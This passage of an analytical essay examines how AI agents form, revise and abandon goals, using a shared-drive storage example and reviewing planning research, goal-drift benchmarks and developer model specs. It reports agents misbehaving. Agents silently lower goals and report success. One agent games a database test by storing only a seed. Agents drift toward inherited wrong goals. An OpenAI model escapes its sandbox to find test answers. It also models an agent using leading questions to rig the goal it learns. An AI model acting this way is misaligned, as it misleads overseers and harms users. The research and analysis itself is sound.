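| Video altogether | Archive Projects, delete Video | 240 GB |

The table may prompt new questions. If 170 GB is enough for next week's footage, the company can have everything else. If it isn't, somebody should ask the finance team how much it would mind fetching files from the archive.

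Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system that provides this kind of help. They regard planning as a process that starts before the goals are fully defined and ends with a plan that satisfies everyone involved. At each step, the user chooses which goals the next plan must achieve, and a classical planner either finds such a plan or reports that none exists. The system then works out two kinds of set:

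- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan achieves them if the user drops any one of them.
- A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the user can drop to make the rest achievable, with no unnecessary goals in it.

In one small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so those two goals form an unsolvable subset, and dropping either one is a correction. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to cancel the match.

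Language models translate between the user and the planner. They turn a question into one of six formal types, such as why a goal isn't satisfied or what would happen if the plan had to include it, and put the formal answer into ordinary language. They can also turn a new wish into a formal goal, so "Never bring kids shopping" becomes a condition that the children are never at the store. In normal use, people can therefore add goals after seeing some plans, which is how a goal might take shape during the work.

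In the user study, which tested something narrower, 131 participants spent up to 15 minutes planning a family's afternoon with 19 possible activities. The study produced 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The researchers gave each activity a value and paid a bonus for plans with a high total. One group chose questions from a fixed list and got standard answers, while the other could also write its own questions to the language models.

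| | Fixed questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average value of best plan (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in value wasn't statistically significant, but people in the conversation group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to find better plans, with a correlation of 0.33, while the other group showed no such pattern. The correlation doesn't show that questions improved plans, because more engaged participants may have both asked more and planned better. The study had no group without explanations, although an earlier study had found that explanations of conflicts were better than none.

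The study can't show whether conversation helps people form goals. Fouilhé and colleagues gave everyone the same task by fixing the activities and their values and switching off the feature for adding goals. The system had computed all 313 corrections beforehand but wasn't given the values. A program with the values could have found the best plan by adding up the value lost under each correction and choosing the smallest total. The participants were therefore searching for the best plan under values the researchers had set, which a computer does better.

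People in a pilot study struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had a language model suggest some. Participants took 61.7% of their questions from its suggestions. The model often suggested asking whether the plan could include any other goals while keeping the current ones. Because that question leaves the user's early choices in place, someone who relied on it might keep adding small activities to a poor first selection and never consider replacing a large one.

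### Discovering a goal or creating one

Suppose the manager looks at the table, talks to finance and settles on a three-year rule. On Fehige's account of ends, this can count as a discovery. If losing recent work would always have upset her once she pictured it properly, the table only helped her notice that. But bad moods, drugs, force of habit and the belief that something is out of reach can all distort how a person reacts to a prospect. One remedy Fehige considers is to ask how she would react in a cool hour, when she is sober, awake and undisturbed. The people in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments were presumably sober and awake, yet many of them ranked the same two bets in opposite orders. Even under good conditions, a person may not have a single reaction to some questions.

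Whether a goal existed before the agent asked about it probably varies from one part of the goal to another. An agent could get some evidence by presenting the same decision in different ways. For example, it might ask two managers how long to keep old files, showing one the storage bill first and the other the folders that would be deleted. If both choose three years and give similar reasons, the company probably already had something close to that goal. If the first chooses one year and the second chooses ten, the order of presentation strongly affected their answers, and the agent shouldn't report either number as what the company wanted.

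A user's later satisfaction with a new goal can be a misleading test of whether it was a good choice. Schmidtz describes a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because years of devotion to it have weakened his capacity to care about anything else, so his satisfaction doesn't show that he chose well. Likewise, a company that has lived with a three-year rule will have built its habits around three years, and may be satisfied with the rule for that reason.

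An agent that helps to create a goal influences it through its choice of questions and examples, and could use that influence to steer the user towards goals that are easy to achieve. Even an agent with no such aim should tell the manager when she is making a decision rather than reporting one. If she thinks she is only describing existing company policy, she has no reason to consult the finance team before answering.

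## Changing a goal after work has begun

Suppose the manager has agreed that the agent should archive Projects and Exports, which would leave 210 GB free. The agent moves Projects at nine on Friday morning and expects 170 GB of free space. At one o'clock it finds only 150 GB. A backup program broke at nine and has been writing error messages to a log on the drive, and the log is growing by 5 GB an hour.

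The agent archives Exports as planned, but this brings free space to only 190 GB. The archive has no room for Video, so in the agent's model the only way left to reach 200 GB is to delete Video. Doing so brings free space to 260 GB and meets the stated goal on Friday. But the log keeps growing, and the drive is full by five o'clock on Sunday, before next week's footage arrives and only 14 hours later than if the agent had kept Video. If somebody repairs the backup program and clears the log instead, the company has its 210 GB and loses nothing.

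Replanning means finding a new plan for the same goal, and here it leads to deleting Video. Goal revision means replacing or amending the goal, for example by adding that the log must stop growing. Goal drift is an unintended change of goal. It would occur if the agent spent a morning archiving and then kept moving folders well past 200 GB, treating archiving as the goal.

Language-model agents have trouble even with replanning. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks where some of their functions failed partway through but another way to finish remained. The agents struggled to find and carry out backup plans. A better replanner wouldn't save the footage, though, because it would only delete Video sooner.

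### What goal reasoning adds to a planner

Goal reasoning is the branch of planning research that deals with agents that choose and change their goals as they act. In its best-known model, goal-driven autonomy, the agent repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. It notices a discrepancy. The agent predicts what it should observe at each stage of the plan and compares this with what it does observe, such as 150 GB instead of 170 GB.
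2. It explains the discrepancy. Perhaps a colleague saved some large files, or perhaps a program is misbehaving. The agent looks at recent changes on the drive and finds the log.
3. It forms a goal that addresses the explanation, in this case that the log stops growing.
4. It chooses among its goals. Stopping the log should come before freeing more space, because the log will fill whatever space the agent frees.

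Explanation is the most important step here, because an agent that skipped it would have only the 10 GB shortfall to work from. It would then set a goal of freeing another 10 GB, which again means deleting Video.

Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022), in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, describe a change of goal in the same form as an action. An action changes the state of the world, while a "refinement" changes the goal. If g is the present goal, s the state and r a refinement, a function β gives the next goal:

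β(g, r, s) = g′

Like an action, a refinement has preconditions, conditions to add and conditions to remove. One for the shared drive might look like this:

```
refinement stop_log(x)
  needs  x is a log on the drive, x is growing,
         and "free ≥ 200" is part of the goal
  adds   "x has stopped growing"
  drops  nothing
```

The agent also receives a set of invariants, which are conditions it should keep true, such as "no log is larger than 1 GB". When an invariant is broken, the agent checks whether its goal should change.

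Designers supply both the invariants and the refinements. An agent with no refinement that covers logs can detect and explain the missing space, but it has no new goal to adopt. The argument that planning can't supply its own standard therefore still applies to goal reasoning. Designers now write rules for changing goals instead of a single goal, which is still a gain because one rule about logs covers many situations that nobody listed. A language model could propose stopping the log without such a rule, because it has learned from many accounts of misbehaving programs. Its rules for changing goals are then implicit in its training, where designers can't easily read or correct them.

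### Which assumptions have to go

Classical planning makes several simplifying assumptions. The researchers who introduced goal-driven autonomy around 2010 dropped most of them at once because they had complicated, unpredictable environments in mind. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues asked how few of the assumptions an agent has to drop before it needs goal reasoning.

| Classical assumption | Goal-driven autonomy (2010) | Minimal version (2022) |
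|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's actions change the world | dropped | kept |
| The agent can see the whole state | dropped | kept |
| Each action has one possible result | dropped | kept |
| Actions take no time | dropped | kept |
| A plan is a fixed sequence of actions | dropped | dropped |
| Planning ends before action begins | dropped | dropped |
| The goal never changes | dropped | dropped |

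The last assumption was so natural that the standard list omitted it, so Cardona-Rivera and colleagues added it. Their example is an adventure game in which the player can see everything nearby and nothing moves unless the player acts. A classical planner could handle each quest, but it has no systematic way to adopt a new goal when a character asks the player to fetch an item. An agent can therefore need goal reasoning even without uncertainty, though an uncertain world gives it more occasions to change its goal.

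Some researchers doubt that goal reasoning is a separate subject. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues cite Paredes and Ruml's argument that it amounts to planning at several levels of abstraction. The shared drive example partly supports this view. If the agent's goal had been "next week's footage fits", stopping the log would have been an ordinary subgoal, provided that the agent's model included the log and a way to stop it. Whether the change counts as replanning or goal revision therefore depends on the starting goal. But the agent received free ≥ 200 without its purpose, and planning from that goal never leads to stopping the log. The distinction also matters in practice, because a user who approved the lower-level goal hasn't necessarily approved everything that might serve the higher-level one.

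### From formulation to abandonment

A goal-reasoning agent usually has many goals at once, at different stages. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (Swoboda, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used "goal lifecycle". The agent first formulates a goal, which means only that the goal may be relevant. It selects the goal if it seems worth pursuing, expands it into one or more plans, commits to one plan, and dispatches it by starting to act.

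In their example, two robots mine and refine a material. Both have the goal of starting the same machine, and the first to claim it goes ahead. The other rejects its goal and waits until a different one becomes possible, such as emptying the machine when it has finished. Swoboda and colleagues let robots share promises about what will soon be true, so the second robot can start planning the emptying while the machine is still running. If the IT department promised to repair the backup program by three o'clock, the company's agent could plan around the repair instead of deleting anything.

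An agent can also abandon a goal before achieving it. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes ActorSim, a system from the US Naval Research Laboratory that tries another plan if the first one fails, defers a goal that isn't achievable yet, and in the worst case drops the goal and formulates new ones. Programmers originally hand-coded its goal-formation rules in Java, so they had to anticipate every strategy it would need.

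Brameld and colleagues let a trainer correct the rules that assign goals to fire engines, ambulances and police in a simulated city after an earthquake. The initial rule is to do nothing. When the trainer sees the system ignoring a buried person, they pause the simulation, assign the goal of digging that person out, and mark the fact that justifies it. The system then changes the rule to "do nothing, except if somebody is buried". One trainer had told the system to clear a blocked road only when a rescue team asked. The trainer later noticed civilians trapped on blocked roads and added those roads as well.

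The system handled 1,380 goals on a map of Montreal without further corrections, using rules it had been taught on a small test city and a map of Kobe. Brameld and colleagues estimate that this approach lets it manage at least ten times as many goals as before. The counts don't measure how well the rescue went. A person also still has to write the rules, but can watch the system make a mistake before writing one.

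### When to reconsider

An agent that reconsidered its goal after every discrepancy would get little done. For example, free space on a shared drive changes whenever somebody saves a document, but most of these changes don't matter.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people have intentions largely because their time to deliberate is limited. With unlimited time, a person could work out the best action afresh at every moment. Instead, people settle some questions in advance and build on the answers. Someone who intends to be in Boston for a meeting on Tuesday can start thinking about trains and needn't consider invitations to be elsewhere that day. Other people can make plans that depend on hers. These benefits disappear if she reconsiders the trip every hour, so people should be reluctant to reconsider their intentions, though she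 ought to think again if the meeting is cancelled. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a design for software agents. The agent's existing plans filter out options that conflict with them, but an override lets an option through if it looks important enough.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured the trade-off between sticking to a plan and reconsidering it. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and later vanish, and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, a cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and others fell in between. Bold agents scored higher when planning took time and the world changed slowly, because cautious ones kept re-examining plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly,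 because they noticed new holes and stopped walking towards ones that had vanished. A bold agent also did better if it reconsidered whenever its target vanished.

A rough calculation shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose a check takes c hours and something makes the goal obsolete λ times an hour on average. If the agent checks every T hours, it spends about c/T of its time on checks. When the goal does become obsolete, the agent works for another T/2 hours on average before it finds out. The total loss per hour is then about

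c/T + λT/2

which is smallest when T = √(2c/λ). If a check takes six minutes and the goal becomes obsolete once in 20 hours, the agent should check every two hours. If the world changes 16 times as fast, it should check every half hour, which is four times as often.

The formula accounts only for the time wasted on obsolete work. Deleting the Video folder does permanent damage, so the agent should also check immediately before any deletion, even if no check is scheduled then. That check would have led the agent to find the log, because to explain why it now needed to delete a folder that wasn't in the plan, it would have had to explain the missing space.

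Designers can build either approach to reconsidering goals into an agent. In *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents*, Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues (2014) treat planning and "goal decision" as separate capabilities, and add a set of preferences that determines when the agent uses each. One agent might observe, revise its goals, plan and act, in that order. Another might alternate between planning and acting, and revise its goals only in certain circumstances. The designer has to answer Bratman's question about when to reconsider by choosing these preferences.

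### Users who change their minds

The simplest reason to revise a goal is that the user asks for the change. The agent then has to work out which earlier instructions still apply and which parts of its work depended on the ones that no longer apply.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary test problems in areas such as programming, arithmetic and database queries into conversations in which a simulated user adds, withdraws and replaces requirements. The final request always matches the original problem, so the original grading still works. On the shared drive, a user might ask for a seven-year rule and later change it to three, or forbid the agent to touch Exports and then withdraw the ban. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would have changed the grade.

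They gave eight models 125 tasks each. The table shows the share that four of them solved completely.

| Model | Final request given at once | Few changes of mind | Many changes of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |

Conversation length explains only a small part of the drop. The average score was 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for a conversation with changes. It was 0.734 in a control with the same number of turns, where the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. Few real users are as indecisive as the simulated user in the hardest condition, who could try and discard five values for a single requirement. That user also never summed up the final request. In a separate test with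 tools, the measured loss disappeared when the user restated the whole request at the end, which people could easily learn to do.

Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help, because a summary can preserve both the old requirement and its replacement. Zhang and colleagues did better with a separate component that keeps a list of the current requirements and removes conclusions the agent drew from withdrawn ones. For example, if the agent marked a folder for deletion under a three-year rule and the manager then chooses seven years, both the rule and the mark have to be removed. The component raised the average score on moderately difficult conversations from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly correct list raised it only to 0.549, so much of the loss remained even when the agent had the right goal. The old requirements were still in the conversation and presumably still affected what the agent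 did.

Changes are harder to handle when they arrive while the agent is acting. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents 60% of the way through each of 165 tasks, such as shopping or managing a code repository. In each interruption, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 38%. Agents that succeeded usually did so within about ten actions of the interruption.

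Agents in the comparison runs never received the update, so these figures don't separate the difficulty of adapting to it from the difficulty of the tasks. The updates were also fairly mild, because they never invalidated work already done. An agent told on Friday afternoon that the company wanted Projects back on the drive would have to undo its work as well as change its plan.

When a user changes a goal, it matters how the agent adapts as well as whether it eventually succeeds. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,835 task sequences for customer-service-style dialogues with shifting goals, and its measures include how long an agent takes to adapt and how many of its tool calls are redundant. On the shared drive, an agent that adapted slowly could do more damage by deleting another folder in the meantime.

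### Goals that turn out to be impossible

Sometimes nobody changes the goal, but it turns out that no plan can achieve it. A language-model agent may not recognise this and may carry on.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made solvable tasks impossible by taking tools away. They ran three strong models on each original task and removed the tools that every successful run had used. For example, an agent can't complete a purchase without the payment tool. People checked a sample of the 1,036 resulting tasks and agreed that over 94% were impossible.

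The nine models had explicit instructions to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Success on the original tasks didn't predict how often a model wrongly continued. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on them, 59.6%, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5. Using separate models to plan and act reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. An agent that refused every task would score zero on this measure, so a low rate is desirable only if the agent still completes the feasible tasks.

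Some of the failures in other tests are hard to excuse. One agent that Shayegani and colleagues tested set an air conditioner to 160°F when instructed to. Another, asked to find a YouTube video from 46 years ago, sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling, although the site opened in 2005. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) covers requests for things that don't exist, such as a missing product or repository. The agents could message the user or report the problem, but they often ignored signs that the task was impossible.

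An agent may also quietly revise a goal it can't meet. With 190 GB free and no acceptable way to free more, the agent might decide that 190 is close enough and report success. The manager might well accept 190 GB if asked, but if the agent doesn't mention the change, the company will plan next week's footage around space it doesn't have.

### Changes that nobody intended

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time, when other goals compete with it or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means. Arike and colleagues tested agents over more than 100,000 tokens of text, and all of them drifted to some extent. They also found evidence that agents increasingly continued the patterns in their recent history as that history grew.

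*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a fund in a simulated stock market, with instructions to maximise profit, while it receives news and messages pressing it to reduce emissions instead. Drift is 0 if the agent holds only stocks that suit its goal and 1 if it holds only stocks that don't. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

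This resistance was fragile. The newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and they could see the record of its decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. An agent that takes over a half-finished task may therefore adopt the previous agent's mistaken goal. If Friday's agent had been deleting folders to keep ahead of the log, Saturday's agent might see the deletions in the record and assume that deleting folders is its job.

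Menon and colleagues also tested planned changes of goal. In one version, they instructed the agent to reduce emissions until a certain point and then maximise profit. Most newer models recognised when to switch, but some switched only partly. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini in the longer simulation, these models invested new money for profit but kept the environmental stocks they already held, although the instructions covered the whole budget.

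In another version, the researchers replaced the goal in the agent's original instructions after 15 steps without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT models, the Gemini models and the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering switched at once. The models that failed had a long record of their own work towards the old goal and no message explaining the new one. An agent is much more likely to switch if the user tells it plainly that the goal has changed.

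An agent can end up with the wrong goal either by drifting from its instructions or by resisting changes to them, so designers can't fix one problem by pushing the agent to the other extreme. An agent that never abandons its first instructions will ignore a manager's correction, and one that always follows the latest instruction will obey a stray message in a document it reads.

### Who may approve a change

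Whether a change counts as a revision or a mistake partly depends on who asked for it. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the system prompt, where a developer's standing instructions usually go, and the opposite goal in a message from the user. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't. The researchers scored switching to the user's goal as a failure to respect the order of authority, but it would have been correct if the user had been entitled to change the goal.

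The agent can freely change its own derived goals, such as which folder on the shared drive to move first. The manager set the 200 GB target, so the manager should decide whether 190 GB will do. Neither necessarily has authority over the backup program, which may belong to the IT department. Stopping it could leave the whole company without backups over the weekend. An agent that fixed the program to serve the purpose of its task might well be right about that purpose and still cause more harm than the log does.

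One reasonable policy is to let the agent do less than it was asked on its own authority, but not more. It doesn't need approval to stop before deleting Video, because the manager can still order the deletion later. It should get approval before it touches a program that the request didn't mention. Doing less can still cause harm, since a full drive may stop people from working. But with 190 GB free and a log that grows by 5 GB an hour, the agent has 38 hours to reach the manager and the IT department and tell them what it found. If nobody replied and the drive were nearly full, a small reversible step, such as compressing the log, would be easier to justify than deleting footage.

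Approval means little if the person doesn't understand what is changing. A manager asked only "May I update the storage goal?" could easily say yes without thinking. The agent should explain that the log caused the shortage, that deleting Video would gain only 14 hours, and that repairing the backup program requires access the agent wasn't given for this task. The manager may then notice something the agent couldn't know, such as that IT is replacing the program that afternoon.

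### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have begun to publish rules on how far their models should go beyond an instruction. OpenAI updated its version, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment when instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the model's work within both.

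Earlier OpenAI guidance is more specific about agents. OpenAI (2025) asked models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so this guidance probably still reflects what OpenAI wants.

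In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider the aim behind them. In one example, which closely resembles the faulty log, someone asks Claude to fix one bug. That person probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but needn't fix them. Anthropic recognises that waiting for people can cause delays in long tasks, and wants Claude to look for ways to ask while it continues with other work. It thinks pausing is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. If Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, it can say so, which Anthropic much prefers to Claude bypassing a safeguard.

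Microsoft puts more emphasis on control. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants the company's most advanced systems to be subordinate and controllable. In September 2026, THE Journal reported that the company's new draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

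All three companies would probably want the agent to report the log before deleting Video, but they might differ on what it should do next. An agent that follows OpenAI's guidance on filling in details might treat a small repair as part of the job if the context suggested that the manager would want it. Anthropic's example favours pointing out the fault and leaving the repair to somebody else. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should miss the Friday deadline rather than break a rule, but that doesn't settle whether the repair would break one.

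These documents describe how the companies want models to behave, and the experiments show that models often behave otherwise. The documents also have gaps. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have had little independent guidance on how to write them. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's update is that several considerations already support the answers to many of its added examples, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. An example about a clearly destructive action teaches little because almost any rule forbids the action. A useful, reversible repair slightly outside the request would be a better test, because the company's purpose supports making it but the limits of the task count against it.

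## Keeping goal definition separate from planning

The agent on the shared drive was looking for a way to reach its goal, and it would also have written any request to change that goal. An agent in that position may propose whichever goal is easiest to meet. One way to avoid this is to have one process decide and record the goal, and a separate planner work towards it with read-only access to the record.

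The record for the shared drive might look like this.

```
Goal record, version 2
  wanted      free ≥ 200 by Friday
              every folder still exists
  purpose     next week's footage fits on the drive
  undecided   may Exports move to the archive?
  owner       the manager
```

The planner works from the "wanted" lines. The purpose is for whoever has to revise those lines. If the planner finds that no plan meets the goal, it reports this, and only the manager can issue version 3.

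### Time, component and authority

Goal definition can be separate from planning in several ways. Separation by time means somebody settles the goal before planning starts. Separation by component means a different program, model or part of a model handles the goal, though goal definition and planning may alternate. Separation by authority means only certain people can approve a change to the goal, whichever program drafts it.

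A design can have any of these without the others. A manager might write a full brief on Monday and let the agent amend it on Tuesday, which separates the work by time but not by authority. A company might have one model draft goals and another plan for them, with nobody checking either. Or a single model might both draft the goal and plan for it, but need the manager's approval for each change to the goal. Evidence that one arrangement works is therefore weak evidence that the others do.

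### Asking why and how

Requirements engineering, the discipline of establishing what software should do, has treated goal definition as a separate task for decades. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) reviews the field's methods. The simplest is to ask why somebody wants a stated goal, which leads to a higher goal. Asking how to achieve that higher goal may then reveal conditions that nobody had stated.

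The company wants 200 GB free so that next week's footage fits. For that to happen, enough space has to be free on Friday, and nothing else can fill it before the footage arrives. The request covered only the first condition.

The same thing happened in a case study of train control in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first list of goals included keeping trains from entering a closed gate. Asking why this mattered led to the goal of keeping trains off a switch in the wrong position. Stopping at closed gates achieves this only if the gate is closed whenever the switch is wrong, a condition missing from the first list.

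The analyst keeps asking how until a single person, device or program can take responsibility for each goal. A goal assigned to the new software is a requirement. A goal assigned to anyone or anything else is an assumption, because the software can't enforce it. The agent can take responsibility for moving folders, but leaving the space free over the weekend is up to everybody else who uses the drive, and to the backup program. The analyst can then test whether the specification is complete:

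R, A, D ⊨ g

Each goal g must follow logically from the requirements R, the assumptions A and the known facts D. "200 GB is free on Friday" doesn't imply that the footage fits on Monday unless A includes "nothing else fills the drive". Writing that assumption down lets other people ask whether it is true.

The test covers only the goals that somebody has listed.

### Obstacles and conflicts

*Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) says that first drafts of goals tend to be too optimistic. A journal may want reviews back within four weeks, but a reviewer might have the wrong deadline in mind, or the request might get lost. The paper calls such a condition an obstacle, meaning one that is possible given the known facts and makes the goal fail if it occurs.

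Analysts look for obstacles by starting from the failure and working back to its causes. The footage might not fit on Monday because the agent freed too little space, because the footage is larger than expected, or because something refilled the drive. Considering the last cause would lead somebody to check which programs write to the drive, and perhaps to limit the size of logs. Other remedies include weakening the goal, giving the job to somebody else and limiting the damage, for example by keeping a spare disk ready. The paper advises doing this analysis before anybody designs the software, when more remedies are available. By one o'clock on Friday, the agent could do little except delete Video or call for help.

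Some goals conflict only in particular circumstances. In the train system, the speed the controller commanded had to stay close to the train's actual speed for safety, but more than 7 mph above it for a smooth ride. These goals are compatible on an open line but conflict when the train is so near an obstacle that the safe margin is 7 mph or less. The remedy was to drop the 7 mph rule in that situation and keep the safety goal.

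The only reason the company can't have 200 GB free on the shared drive and keep Exports there without deleting a folder is that the archive is 10 GB too small to hold both Projects and Video. An archive 10 GB larger would satisfy everybody. The agent can't find this remedy by searching for plans, because none of its actions enlarges the archive. A list of wishes the company could give up wouldn't include it either.

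These methods take work. By 2001, van Lamsweerde's group had used its own version in 11 industrial projects. One of them, a copyright management system, had 65 goals and a 115-page document. The group found the method valuable, but the review doesn't compare these projects with similar ones that did without it. That much documentation would be excessive for a shared drive, but a language model could generate the "why" and "how" questions and draft a list of obstacles in a few minutes.

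### A database that stored nothing

Even careful people leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever a client saved under a given name. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the clients' data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only a seed from which it could recompute each value when a test read it.

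The written requirements didn't state that the database must keep what clients give it, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought of this. They call the difference between what people want and what they write down the "requirement gap". A separate "model gap" lies between the test conditions and the real world, where data isn't predictable. Sometimes the requirement gap causes a failure by itself. In another case, an optimiser meant to balance work among the parts of a neural network improved its score by giving some parts no work.

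The remedy that Krentsel and colleagues propose has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

The requirements R, the model of the environment M and the evaluator stay fixed during the inner loop. In the outer loop, people use evidence from deployment to revise any of the three, and then the inner loop runs again. Agents can look for omissions and draft changes, but the people accountable for the result have the authority to decide what counts as acceptable.

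The database case complicates the argument for separation, because the requirements were already fixed while the agent worked, and the agent exploited them as written. Fixing incomplete requirements in place preserves their gaps. The outer loop helps because it calls for people to correct the requirement and the test as well as the program, so the next agent can't exploit the same gap.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed. People can often judge a particular result without being able to state the rule behind their judgement, and their criteria change as they see results. A program trained to predict their judgements might match every recorded one and still be wrong about a new case. The exceptions are narrow, such as a circuit that only has to add two 8-bit numbers correctly. Extra reviewers don't solve the problem if they work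 from the same documents. For example, a second agent that checks a plan against free ≥ 200 will approve deleting Video.

Locking the goal record also doesn't guarantee that the planner follows it. An agent can invent a requirement, such as discarding database entries after thirty days, and act on it while the written requirements stay the same. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recommends putting hard limits outside the model, since telling an agent not to use a system is weaker than removing the agent's credentials. The company could give the planner an account that can read the goal record but can't edit it or delete folders.

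The limits themselves have to work. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test escaped its supposedly isolated environment and, while looking for the test's answers, compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### When the agent gains from the answer

A more theoretical argument for separation is that an agent still learning its goal already has some goal, which can affect what it tries to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that its programmers will answer "cake" if it asks. The agent avoids asking because asking would lead it to bake one cake, for an expected value of 1, while staying undecided and causing three deaths has an expected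 value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The shared drive provides a less violent example. Suppose the company rewards the agent for achieving whichever goal the manager sets. The easy goal is to have 200 GB free, and the agent achieves it 95% of the time. The hard goal also requires that every folder survive and that finance can open Exports each morning, and the agent achieves it 40% of the time. If the agent words its question neutrally, the manager chooses the hard goal 80% of the time. If it asks "Shall I just clear out the old folders, so you have your space in ten minutes?", she always agrees to the easy one.

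| Question | Agent's expected score | Chance that the manager gets what she would have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Leading | 0.95 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |

The leading question nearly doubles the agent's score and cuts the manager's chance of getting what she wanted by more than half. The second figure assumes that achieving the easy goal is worthless to her if she would have chosen the hard one. Each percentage point that the wording adds to the chance of her choosing the easy goal raises the agent's expected score by 0.55 points, so training on this reward would favour such wording even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Armstrong lists other ways to influence an answer, including choosing whom to ask and asking when people are tired.

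He proposes a condition that rules this out. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each goal after learning must equal the probability it gives that goal now. The neutral question meets the condition. The agent gives the hard goal a probability of 0.8 before asking, and the answer will change that to 1 with probability 0.8 or to 0 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.8. The leading question fails the condition because the average is 0. The condition must also hold given any further fact. Otherwise, an agent that didn't yet know which goal was hard could still gain by avoiding the news that the hard one was right.

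*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can shift the goal it expects, on average, to learn, and "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. In the paper's main example, a child learns which career to pursue by asking a parent. If the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, the child can learn that answer but not influence it.

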